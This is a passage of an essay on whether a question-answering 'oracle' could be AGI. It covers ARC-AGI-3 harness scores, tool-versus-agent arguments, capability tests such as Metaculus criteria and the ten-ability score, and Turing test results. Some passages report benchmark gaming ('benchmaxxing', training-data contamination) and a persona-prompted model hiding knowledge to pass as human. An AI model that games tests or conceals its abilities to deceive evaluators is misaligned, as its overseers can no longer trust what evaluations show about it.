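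The puzzle scores have the same problem. While solving puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 used the code that ARC-AGI uses to turn numbers into colors, though nobody had told it the code or named the test. The foundation took this as a sign that Gemini's training had included a lot of ARC-AGI material. If GPT-5.6's training did too, its 92.5 per cent may overstate how well it could answer unfamiliar questions, and the gap between its skill at answering and its skill at acting may have been smaller than the difference between its two scores.

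The evidence as a whole suggests that a model can be good at answering without being good at acting, though this gap did not last among the best models. The models that did best on the puzzles in July did badly on the games, but by November the best models did very well on both. Because developers were working on both skills, this doesn't show that skill at answering turned into skill at acting.

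### The model or the model with its harness

Astra scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on what the test is ranking. TNW argues that an assembled system earned the higher score, while OpenAI sells a model. The foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness.

One reason to be strict about harnesses is that the people who write them can end up doing part of the thinking. A team at Duke University built a harness that let a model run code to search its own record of a game. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without the harness and 97.1 per cent with it. In another game, it scored 0 per cent either way. The foundation concluded that a specially engineered harness can raise scores on games the harness's makers have seen without helping on others.

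According to The Decoder, Chollet would exclude harnesses custom-made for the benchmark but allow general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and costs. That seems right, because an addition that would help equally with a task its makers had never imagined is more like a memory than a hint. Retained reasoning is such an addition, and people playing the games also keep their reasoning from one move to the next.

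However, no one can rank a model without a harness, because a model by itself is a file of numbers. Even the Standard harness has to show the model the screen, carry its notes forward and make its moves. Evaluators can only choose how much help to allow, and a score means little without a description of that help.

Neither of Astra's scores applies to the hospital oracle, because the oracle keeps no record of its moves. It might do as well as Astra if it had a notebook, but then the player would be the oracle and the notebook together.

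### Five steps from an oracle to an agent

A notebook is most of what the oracle needs in order to become part of an agent. The official prompt for ARC-AGI-3 is only five sentences long. It tells the model that it is playing a game and should win, asks for the next action, and explains that the harness will carry out that action and keep the reply for the next turn. The model never does anything except answer. The harness that could keep the hospital oracle working all day would do the same job in five steps:

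1. A program sends the oracle a goal that a doctor has set, such as keeping the patients on one ward stable, along with the latest readings and the question "What should be done next?"
2. The oracle answers as it would answer anyone. Because one patient's potassium is dangerously high, it recommends a heart tracing and a repeat blood test.
3. The program turns this answer into orders on the hospital's computers.
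4. It adds the orders to a log, together with any results that come back.
5. It sends the goal, the log and the newest readings to the oracle, asks the same question again, and continues until somebody stops it.

At noon, the oracle and the program together detect that nobody has done the blood test, because the log contains an order but no result. Yet the oracle itself is unchanged, and Scientist AI would also be unchanged if someone put it in such a loop.

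The combination doesn't set its own goals, since the doctor supplied one at the start. A programmer could change that by having the program submit the question "What should the goal be?" every Monday. But that extra line of code doesn't settle whether the resulting goals would be the system's *own*, which is what Calderonio and his critics disagreed about.

The loop works only if the answers in the second step are good. By definition, the hospital oracle answers any question in any field as well as an expert, including "What should be done next?" So its skill at acting can't fall far below its skill at answering, except where speed, memory or access to equipment limits it. Real systems can have a much wider gap between the two skills. But a system that answers medical questions brilliantly and gives foolish advice about what to try next doesn't meet the oracle's definition, because it answers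 some questions badly.

### Why tools might not stay tools

If the loop is so easy to build, somebody will probably build it. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, made the best-known version of this argument in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He was responding to proposals to make AI safe by having it only give information while people take all the actions.

His economic argument is that people are slow. If a doctor has to read and approve each of the oracle's recommendations, the hospital pays for her time and the patient waits. A hospital that lets the program act immediately can treat more patients with the same staff, which puts pressure on its competitors to do the same. The pressure grows as the recommendations improve, because the doctor changes fewer of them and her approval looks more like a formality.

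Gwern also argues that agents will be better at answering questions. Thinking and learning involve many choices, such as which examples to study, how long to work on a problem and when to consult a database. These choices are actions, and a system that learns to make them well will reach better answers than one that follows a fixed procedure. If that is right, removing all agency from an oracle would make its answers worse.

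Astra's behavior in PRO-LONG, a more elaborate harness that let it write and run programs, fits this argument. According to ARC Prize, in a maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols, then checked its predictions against what happened. An oracle without tools would have had to do all of this through its own reasoning.

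The choices in Gwern's second argument nevertheless need only a weak form of agency. A developer could let a system decide how long to think and what to look up without letting it order a blood test. The hospital oracle already takes intermediate steps towards an answer, so it has some of this freedom. Gwern's argument shows that an oracle with no internal choices would probably be a poor one, but not that a good oracle must act on the outside world.

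Eric Drexler, who proposed comprehensive AI services, thinks organizations can use very capable AI without having one system do all the planning, choosing and acting. In *The Open Agency Model* (2023), he describes how they could divide this work. In the hospital, one AI system might propose several treatment plans and another might look for faults in them. A doctor would choose a plan, staff or simpler software would carry it out, and another system would watch the results. Large organizations already divide complicated projects this way, and no single part needs to pursue the overall goal.

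Gwern can accept that such an arrangement is possible and still doubt that it will survive competition. The outcome probably depends on whether delays or mistakes do more harm. Hospitals have long separated prescribing a drug from dispensing it, although one person could do both more quickly, because the second check catches errors that can kill. A company defending its computers against an automated attack has much less time for a second check. Drexler's division could therefore last in medicine but disappear from network security.

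Neither argument settles whether an oracle could be AGI. Gwern's economic argument is a forecast about what people will build. Even if people would be sure to run an oracle in a loop as an agent, it could already have been generally intelligent before they did.

### What a general agent must contain

*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind, bears more directly on the relation between the two skills. It proves that, under certain assumptions, any agent that reliably achieves a wide enough range of goals over many steps must have learned a world model, in the sense that someone who watched its choices could work out from them the probabilities that govern its environment.

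The proof works by offering the agent carefully chosen goals. Suppose a faulty key in a game moves a piece only 30 per cent of the time. The experimenter lets the agent choose between two goals for the next 100 presses: the piece moves at most 50 times, or it moves more than 50 times. A capable agent chooses the first, which is much easier to achieve. The experimenter then lowers the number. At 10, the agent chooses the second goal. It switches somewhere near 30, which shows that it behaves as though the key works about 30 per cent of the time. Longer tests give a more exact estimate, so an agent that can handle longer goals must contain a more accurate model.

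The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, fixed rules and nothing hidden from the agent, and hospitals don't fit that description. It also doesn't cover agents that optimize only for the immediate result of each action. Richens and his colleagues show that such agents need not contain a world model.

Within those limits, the result supports the view that an oracle could be AGI. It means that a general agent contains the knowledge needed to answer questions about the effects of actions. The method used in the proof extracts those answers, so an experimenter could in principle get a limited oracle out of an agent.

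Richens and his colleagues did not show the converse, that anything with a world model is an agent or could even become a good one. A weather forecasting program contains a model of the atmosphere but has no goals. Someone who knows the rules of chess has a perfect model of what each legal move does, but she may still play badly because she can't search through enough continuations to find a good one. A loop around an oracle that only predicted outcomes would have the same difficulty, because it would have to find promising actions before the oracle could predict their results. Finding those actions is a large part of the skill in medicine or chess.

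### Where the agent begins and ends

It is unclear exactly what became an agent when the hospital switched on the loop. The oracle didn't change, and the program around it is too simple to account for much of the agency. David Abel and colleagues, also mostly at Google DeepMind, offer a way to resolve this in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They argue that whether a system has agency depends on the frame of reference, much as a train passenger's speed depends on whether it is measured relative to her seat or to the track.

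Abel and his colleagues make a philosophical argument about four conditions that earlier writers had proposed for agency. Under these conditions, an agent must have a boundary separating it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have goals, and adapt its behavior to what happens. They argue that each condition depends on a choice by the observer.

The hospital illustrates all four. If the boundary goes around the oracle alone, its actions are replies and the blood test belongs to the outside world. If the boundary also includes the program, the system acts by ordering the test. Whether the system is the source of that action depends on whether the observer traces it back to the oracle's answer or to the doctor who set the goal. The observer also has to say which goals count, because if "doing whatever it does" is a goal, almost anything has one, and even a stone achieves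 it perfectly. The oracle always gives the same reply to the same message, so only the combination of oracle and program adapts, as its log grows.

Agency can depend on the choice of frame without being a matter of taste. Once someone has chosen a frame, there can be a definite answer to whether a system is an agent, just as a train has a definite speed relative to the ground. Some frames also suit a purpose better than others. A nurse who wants to know whether more blood tests will appear during the night should include the program, since she would predict wrongly if she left it out. But Abel and his colleagues give no general rule for choosing a frame, and two people with different purposes may have no reason to agree on one.

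The supplier that sold the hospital its oracle can therefore truthfully say that it sold a system that only answers questions, even though a patient would also be right to say that an AI agent ordered her blood test. Whether Drexler's organization counts as an agent also depends on where we draw the boundary. None of the AI systems inside it pursues the overall goal, but if we treat the whole organization as one system, including the doctor who chooses the plan, that system is an agent that treats patients.

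## The view that capability tests decide

People who want capability tests to decide what counts as AGI would rather avoid long arguments like the one the hospital's supplier and its patient could have about whether an AI agent ordered the blood test. They would agree on some tasks and a pass mark, then run the tests. Any system that passed would count as AGI, regardless of how it worked inside.

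Medical researchers follow a similar rule when they test a drug. They write down before the trial which result will count as success, so that they can't choose one afterwards. Suppose a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to improve any one symptom. A company that measured twenty unrelated symptoms would have a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one apparent improvement to advertise. An AI company that tests a new model on dozens of benchmarks has much the same opportunity to pick a favourable result afterwards.

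Nobody had agreed on such a rule before the announcements about Astra. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, called the model's release the start of "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, test or threshold. Both companies also profit from excitement about AI. If a pass mark had been widely accepted a few years earlier, people could have checked the claims against it.

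A fixed pass mark would restrain sceptics too. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues complain in *A Definition of AGI* (2025) that the criteria for AGI keep shifting as AI systems master tasks that once seemed to require human intellect. A sceptic who had accepted a pass mark in 2020 couldn't reasonably raise it in 2026 just because a machine had reached it.

### Jobs, coffee and a degree

Lists of feats for machines are older than the term AGI. In 1970, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* He didn't say how well they would have to do these things. Later proposals are a little more exact.

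The computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed the *employment test* in 2005. A machine passes the test for a job if it can do that job acceptably, and the share of human jobs that machines can do measures progress toward human-level AI. Nilsson hoped for systems that could learn many jobs, as people do, rather than a separate program for each. OpenAI's charter uses a similar standard, with a rough pass mark of "most economically valuable work".

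In the *coffee test*, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. The recipe is simple, but the machine has to find the coffee, work out how to use an unfamiliar appliance and avoid breaking anything. Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, proposed the *robot student test*, in which a robot must enroll at a university, take classes as human students do, and earn a degree. That takes several years of learning, so the test is much harder to pass by preparing for one set of questions.

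### Ten tasks and a bet

In December 2024 the scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of generative AI, made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They list ten tasks in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000.

Four of the tasks are within reach of ordinary adults:

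- following a new film, including when to laugh
- answering questions about a new novel
- writing short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts
- learning the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours

Two of the tasks require an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs that cite no imaginary cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. The last four would be hard for even the most capable people alive: writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays, making Nobel-caliber discoveries, and translating mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

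A collection of ten unrelated programs can't win the bet, though developers may tailor a system somewhat to each task. The cost should also be modest, at around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. A panel that both men accept will decide the outcome, with broad discretion and months to deliberate if it needs them. It will need that discretion because some criteria, such as whether a novel deserves a Pulitzer, require more judgment than counting invented cases in a legal brief.

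The hospital oracle could probably do six of the ten tasks, because the film, the novel, the obituaries, the briefs, the code and the proofs each require a written answer to material that somebody supplies. It would fail at the video game unless someone put it in a loop, and it could hardly make most kinds of Nobel-caliber discovery without a laboratory. The result would depend on the books and screenplays. If writing a novel on request counts as answering a question, and the experts it equals include prize-winning novelists, the oracle would do exactly eight tasks and pass.

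### Metaculus's two sets of criteria

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events, so it needs criteria exact enough to establish when an event has happened. Its easier set is for "weakly general" AI. As worded in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an early version of the question, it requires one system to do four things:

- pass a Turing test, which means seeming human in conversation, at the standard of a contest called the Loebner Silver Prize
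- score at least 90 per cent on questions that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to
- match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten such exams
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen alone, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play

The harder set, for "general" AI, requires the system to pass a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to expose it, and to assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. The system must also average at least 90 per cent on a large collection of exam questions and solve at least 90 per cent of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* has a March 2026 copy of this question, when the forecasters' central estimate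 for such a system was September 2032.

The question's wording has varied somewhat. *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on the prediction market Manifold, also requires at least 75 per cent in every subject of the exam collection, whereas the March 2026 text sets a minimum only for the average. A system with perfect marks in 52 of the 57 subjects and zero in the other five, perhaps including clinical knowledge, would average 91 per cent. It would meet the March 2026 requirement but not Manifold's.

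Manifold also gives three ways to settle the question. Someone can demonstrate a system that meets all the criteria, the developers can make a "confident credible statement" that their system would meet them, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts can decide by majority vote. Accepting a developer's statement, even a credible one, is odd in a rule that ought to protect people from hype.

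### Ten abilities with equal weight

Hendrycks, Song and their co-authors use a longer test. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and they take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence. Psychologists developed this theory by giving people many mental tests and studying which scores rise and fall together. It has one general factor at the top, a set of broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Kevin McGrew, who helped develop the theory, co-authored the definition, as did Marcus and Bengio.

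Each of ten broad abilities contributes up to 10 points to an "AGI score", and a score of 100 per cent counts as AGI. The last two columns of the table describe invented systems that show a weakness of the method.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Even system | Forgetful system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
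| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | **90%** | **90%** |

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only the two real scores. Those scores show how uneven the leading models of 2023 and 2025 were, but not how Astra would do.

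Suppose the hospital had to choose between the two invented systems, which have the same total score. The even one is slightly below full marks at everything. The forgetful one is perfect at nine abilities but can't form a lasting memory, so a patient who mentions an allergy on Monday has to mention it again on Tuesday. Hendrycks and colleagues give nearly the same example, describing a system with a 90 per cent score and no memory storage as having a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

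Another remedy is to change how the scores combine. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) treats general intelligence as adequacy in every domain and compares models at different settings of an exponent, *p*. With the ten scores written as fractions from s₁ to s₁₀, the generalized average is

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. The smaller p is, the less strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. At p = 1/2, the even system still scores 90 per cent, but the forgetful one drops to 81 and GPT-5 drops from 57 to 49. As p approaches 0, the total for any system that scores zero on even one ability falls to zero. The choice of p can therefore change a system's score a great deal, and no experiment can show which value is correct.

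The oracle would score 90 per cent at most, because it stores nothing between questions. Its lack of agency would barely lower its score. Planning is worth 1 point, and the sample task is to find a 14-day itinerary for three cities that fits the available flights. The oracle could do that easily, since it only has to write the plan. Adapting to feedback is worth another point. The test is a card-sorting game in which the player hears only "right" or "wrong" and has to infer the rule, which the oracle could do if someone showed it the earlier rounds.

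### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives agency a larger role. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Executive functions include planning and impulse control. Generation includes operating a computer and controlling a body as well as producing text.

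Some of the narrower abilities are the ones that were missing in the hospital. *Prospective memory* means remembering to do a planned thing at the right moment. Someone would need it to notice in the afternoon that nobody had ordered the blood test. *Stimulus-driven attention* means turning to something new and important, such as a dangerous potassium reading. A system could know all of medicine and still do badly on both.

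Under this framework, evaluators first give the system a wide range of tasks that are not in its training data, and an independent party audits the tasks and results. They then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system beats on each faculty. The researchers do not combine these results into a single score, and they say that a system below the human median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world work.

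They don't set an official pass mark for AGI, however, or score any existing model. The framework describes how to build a test, but most of that test doesn't exist yet. They say that good tests are still lacking for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, among other abilities. Google launched a public competition to create some of them, with $200,000 in prizes, according to 吴 (2026) in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*.

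The researchers also separate what a system *can* do from what it *tends* to do, such as how willingly it takes risks. Anyone who thinks the oracle lacks only initiative could call its silence about the potassium a tendency, like a shy doctor's silence in a meeting. But that comparison holds only if the oracle has noticed the problem, as the doctor has.

### What the oracle would pass

The table applies each proposal to the oracle alone, with no notebook or loop.

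| Test | Multi-step action? | Body? | Would the oracle pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test | Yes, for nearly all jobs | For many jobs | Only for jobs that consist of giving advice |
| Coffee test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Robot student test | Yes | Yes, as worded | No, though it would do well in written exams |
| Ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage) | For some tasks | No | Perhaps, with exactly eight |
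| Metaculus, "weakly general" | Yes, for the video game | No | No, because of the video game |
| Metaculus, "general" | Yes, for the model car | Yes | No, because of the model car |
| Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Hardly at all | No | No, because it stores no memories |
| *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* | Yes | Unclear, though it lists motor control | No, if it must reach the human median in memory and learning |

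The oracle doesn't clearly pass any of these tests, which may surprise people who expect tests to support the view that competence is enough. It fails three of them partly because it has no body, and it fails the ten-abilities test because of its memory, which has little to do with pursuing goals.

A notebook might repair the memory, but not everyone would accept that fix. Hendrycks, Song and their co-authors call such additions "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness. They argue that giving a model a very long record to reread takes a lot of computation and doesn't work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. The DeepMind researchers would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, partly because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together. They admit this is a bit like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when she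 picks up a calculator. An oracle with a good notebook could therefore get credit for memory in DeepMind's evaluation but not in Hendrycks and Song's.

### Astra and the proposed tests

On 10 September 2026, a week after Astra's release, the AGI Society compared the model with the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. The society, which is connected with a long-running academic conference on AGI, concluded that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. It also found that nobody had tested Astra directly on some abilities proposed as parts of general intelligence. For Turing's imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something its designers can't explain, the society listed only evidence from earlier GPT models.

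The results Astra did have varied widely. OpenAI reported 97.6 per cent on a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, 72.6 per cent on a test of using a computer, and only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes as a test of completing business workflows across several applications. These scores show that Astra had plenty of room to improve on some tasks that companies pay for. They don't prove that it is worse at office work than at mathematics, because the tests' scales aren't comparable.

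The AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the AGI claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof and Astra had helped to formalize and check it, so most of the credit belongs to the internal model. To prevent achievements from being combined in this way, Metaculus requires a "unified" system, and Marcus and Brundage rule out using ten separate ones.

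### Passing a test without settling the question

Tests can't decide whether a system is AGI if people disregard the result. Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC-AGI-3, but the foundation that runs the test declined to call the model AGI. The change to the Metaculus question is more awkward for defenders of tests. The question about "weakly general" AI originally asked about "Artificial General Intelligence", so a system that would once have counted as AGI would now count as only weakly general under nearly the same criteria. Blockchain News reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote in February 2026 that leading models had already met several of the criteria.

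A standard set early can also be a poor one. The consultancy Forrester predicted that a first stage of "competent" AGI would arrive between 2026 and 2030, and it now says in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* that this is happening. But the first stage requires a system to work well only "within a specific domain under close supervision", and many people would call such a system narrow.

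Defenders can reply that nobody broke a promise over ARC-AGI-3. Live Science quotes Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, as saying that the foundation made clear at launch that a top score would not prove AGI. A test can only settle a question for people who agreed beforehand to accept its result. The ten abilities at least come with such a commitment, because the paper that proposes them explicitly states that 100 per cent means AGI.

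People also sometimes have a good reason to change a test. Many once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess at the highest level, until Deep Blue did it by searching enormous numbers of moves. Dropping chess as a test was a sensible response to that evidence. It would have been suspicious only if the critics' reason for dropping it applied to nothing except the result they disliked.

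Marcus has put his name to two standards. According to the AGI Society, he responded to Huang by citing the ten tasks, which are much harder than matching a well-educated adult. He published them in 2024, so he can't have devised them to exclude Astra. But he and Brundage said only that doing eight would be strong evidence of generality. Doing fewer can't be strong evidence against it, because hardly any human could do eight.

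### Whether the tests measure generality

A school exam can cover a small part of a subject because students who do well on that part usually know the rest. Similarly, a few hours of testing can reveal a lot about a person's intelligence because people who are good at one sort of mental task tend to be good at others. Nobody can assume the same of machines. GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing memories, a combination that would be very strange in a healthy adult.

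*AI Evaluation* (2014) distinguishes tasks from abilities for this reason. An ability is a property of the test-taker that helps with a range of tasks, and general intelligence would be the ability that helps with all cognitive tasks. A score shows how a system did on particular tasks, and evaluators have to infer the ability from it. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, doubts that any one test could support that inference. He told Information Age that the word "general" probably means "there will never be a single test".

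A test score is weaker evidence of general intelligence when developers prepare for the test. Live Science reports that Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, criticize what they call "benchmaxxing," which means running a test repeatedly with slightly different prompts or settings to find the best score. OpenAI had revised several of Astra's figures after publication. An independent index by the firm Artificial Analysis placed Astra no higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

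Better testing could address most of these problems. Evaluators can keep the questions secret and have outsiders run the tests. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions or using similar but distinct ones, which would expose a system that had memorized the answers. They also define the abilities to be tested by describing tasks instead of fixing a set of questions, so evaluators can switch to new questions when developers have trained a system on the old ones. However, two evaluators using these descriptions may grade the same system differently.

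There is also some evidence that AI systems have something like a general factor. Hendrycks, Song and their co-authors cite two 2024 studies which found that many AI capabilities correlate strongly with the amount of computing used in initial training. That makes a broad battery of tests more informative. But the correlation is across models, and one model can still have a large gap, as GPT-5 did. Testing many abilities separately seems the best way to find such gaps, but the DeepMind researchers concede that someone still has to establish how well scores on each faculty predict performance in real work.

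### Who chooses what goes on the test

Even with better questions, evaluators can disagree about what the questions should cover, and some of those choices decide whether a body or agency counts towards AGI. Marcus once included a physical task, working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, in a list for a proposed bet about AGI (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022). Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks out of their 2024 bet because they didn't want it to depend on advances in hardware, and because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. Those reasons are sensible for a bet, but they have nothing to do with what AGI is.

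The psychological theory leaves just as much room for choice. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that a well-known version lists 16 broad abilities, and that Hendrycks, Song and their co-authors exclude six physical or sensory ones. They explain that they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability:

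generality = 0.5 × average cognitive score + 0.5 × sensorimotor score

A system with perfect cognitive scores and no ability to move would get 50 per cent on this measure, but 100 per cent if physical ability carried no weight. The system and the theory of intelligence are the same in both cases.

Agency raises the same difficulty. Aguilera Briones observes that the ten-ability definition leaves out autonomous agency but doesn't specify whether a system may wait for a prompt before showing each ability. The theory doesn't settle this because psychologists developed it for people, who come to a test with their own goals, so whoever adapts it for machines has to decide.

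IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* notes that the human standard is also a choice. The tasks in Metaculus's older criteria had to be easy for a typical college-educated person, while those in the harder set only have to be possible for "at least some humans". The DeepMind researchers compare a system with adults who have finished secondary school. A system could beat most of those adults and still fail a test that only a few people can pass.

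The best defense of using capability tests is that every definition of AGI involves choices like these, and a published test makes them visible. Critics can see that planning is worth 1 point out of 100 and argue that it should be worth 20. They can't do this when an executive just feels that AGI has arrived. Evaluators could also report agency and physical skill separately, as Morris and colleagues do with autonomy, so readers could apply their own weights.

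That defense is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that tests decide *by themselves*. Suppose two of the hospital's directors each fix a pass mark before the oracle arrives. One asks it to diagnose a thousand difficult cases correctly, and the other asks it to look after a ward for a night. The oracle passes the first test and fails the second, and neither director has changed their pass mark. To agree on whether it is AGI, they would have to agree on which test to use, and running both tests again wouldn't settle that.

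## The view that expert and public opinion decides

The hospital's two directors can't agree on a test, but they could ask whether other people call the oracle AGI. If doctors, engineers and journalists all did and nobody objected, a director who still thought the matter open would look stubborn. On this view, AGI comes to be recognized as informed people gradually change how they talk. On a stronger version, their acceptance is what makes a system AGI, so once they agree, they can't be wrong.

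### Turing's two forecasts

Alan Turing predicted a change of this kind in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced the imitation game. He expected both the use of words and educated opinion to shift enough by the end of the century that people would be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

He didn't think opinion could answer the question, though. At the start of the paper, he considered defining "machine" and "think" by how people commonly use the words. That would mean answering "Can machines think?" with a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. He proposed a game instead. In his first version, a man and a woman answer a judge's typed questions from another room, and the man tries to pass as the woman. A machine then takes the man's place. In the version most people now call the Turing test, the judge exchanges messages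 with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person.

Turing also predicted that in about fifty years machines would play the imitation game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes of questions. But a machine could do that while educated people still denied that it thinks, and this is roughly what happened.

### A pass in 2025

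For *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California San Diego ran the test with nearly 300 participants, some of them undergraduates and the rest recruited online. Each judge spent five minutes exchanging messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then chose which was human. If judges couldn't tell the difference, they would choose the machine half the time.

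Jones and Bergen gave some of the models a *persona prompt*, which told them to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The researchers gave the other models only basic instructions. They also included ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements into questions.

| System | Persona prompt? | How often judges took it for the human |
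|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Yes | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | Yes | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | No | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 seemed human more often than the actual humans did. Even without the persona, the model met the standard in Turing's forecast, because judges identified it correctly only 64 per cent of the time. Turing's date was about 25 years too early, but this forecast was otherwise good.

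The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's score, but it is hard to believe that it also doubled the model's intelligence. The prompt worked partly by making the model withhold information it could have given. Turing expected this, and suggested that a machine playing the game would make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. A system with expert knowledge in every field, such as the hospital oracle, would have to hide some of it to pass, because a judge who asked about a rare disease and then about Roman law would soon notice that no ordinary person knows so much.

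ELIZA's result is also a problem for the view that human judges should decide. ELIZA did slightly better than GPT-4o, which is far more capable. In an earlier trial by Jones and Bergen, some judges thought ELIZA was too bad to be a modern AI, so they concluded it was an uncooperative person.

These weaknesses partly explain why passing the test didn't convince people that machines think. The conversations also lasted only five minutes, and many judges spent them on small talk. A longer test with determined judges would be harder, which is why Metaculus asks for two hours.

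But familiarity probably mattered too. By 2025 hundreds of millions of people had used chatbots and formed their own opinion of them, so they learned little from a formal result. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer remarks that AI learned to talk like a human a long time ago. He then describes his own idea of AGI as a system that keeps learning after its training. He doesn't seem to think that meeting the old standard settled anything.

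### The AI effect

People who work on AI have complained for decades that when a machine does something that seemed to require intelligence, people decide that the task never required it. They call this the *AI effect*, and the computer scientist Larry Tesler summed it up around 1970 by defining intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Turing had noticed people's related habit of saying that no machine would ever do certain things, such as enjoy strawberries and cream, fall in love or do something really new. He suspected that they were generalizing from the limited machines they had seen.

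Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin looked for a version of the effect in experiments published as *The AI Effect* (2023). They first had people rate how far AI could share various human attributes. People thought AI could share attributes such as using logic, remembering things and using language, but that having a personality, being moral, having relationships and having desires were distinctively human. Other participants then read an article about either advances in AI or something unrelated, such as the remarkable abilities of trees, and rated how essential each attribute was to being human.

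Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential than the other participants did, even though the article contained no argument about human nature. Learning that machines were catching up with people was apparently enough to make readers value the attributes machines still lacked.

Santoro and Monin asked about being human, not about intelligence, so their results don't show directly how people judge AGI. But desires were among the attributes that became more important, and a demand that AGI must want things could easily arise in the same way. An expert who had never mentioned wanting before 2022 and began to require it once chatbots could pass exams could fairly be suspected of this. Roli and colleagues are harder to suspect, because their argument rests on a theory of living cells that doesn't depend on what chatbots can do. Even a demand that began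 as a reaction could still be correct.

The AI effect is more of a problem for anyone who wants to wait for agreement. If people raise their standard after every success, they might not agree until many years after a system has met any standard they would have accepted beforehand, or they might never agree. But people do sometimes stop arguing about a word. Many programs now display the word "thinking" while they prepare an answer, and few users complain. Most of those users might still say no if asked seriously whether the program thinks, so this isn't quite what Turing predicted.

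### Who sees an agent in a chatbot

Some social scientists would apply Turing's approach to agency as well. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, argue that agency is a status rather than a property that a system has more or less of, and that people give this status to one another, and sometimes to machines, depending on the situation and on whom they want to hold responsible. The useful question for research is therefore when people start treating something as an agent.

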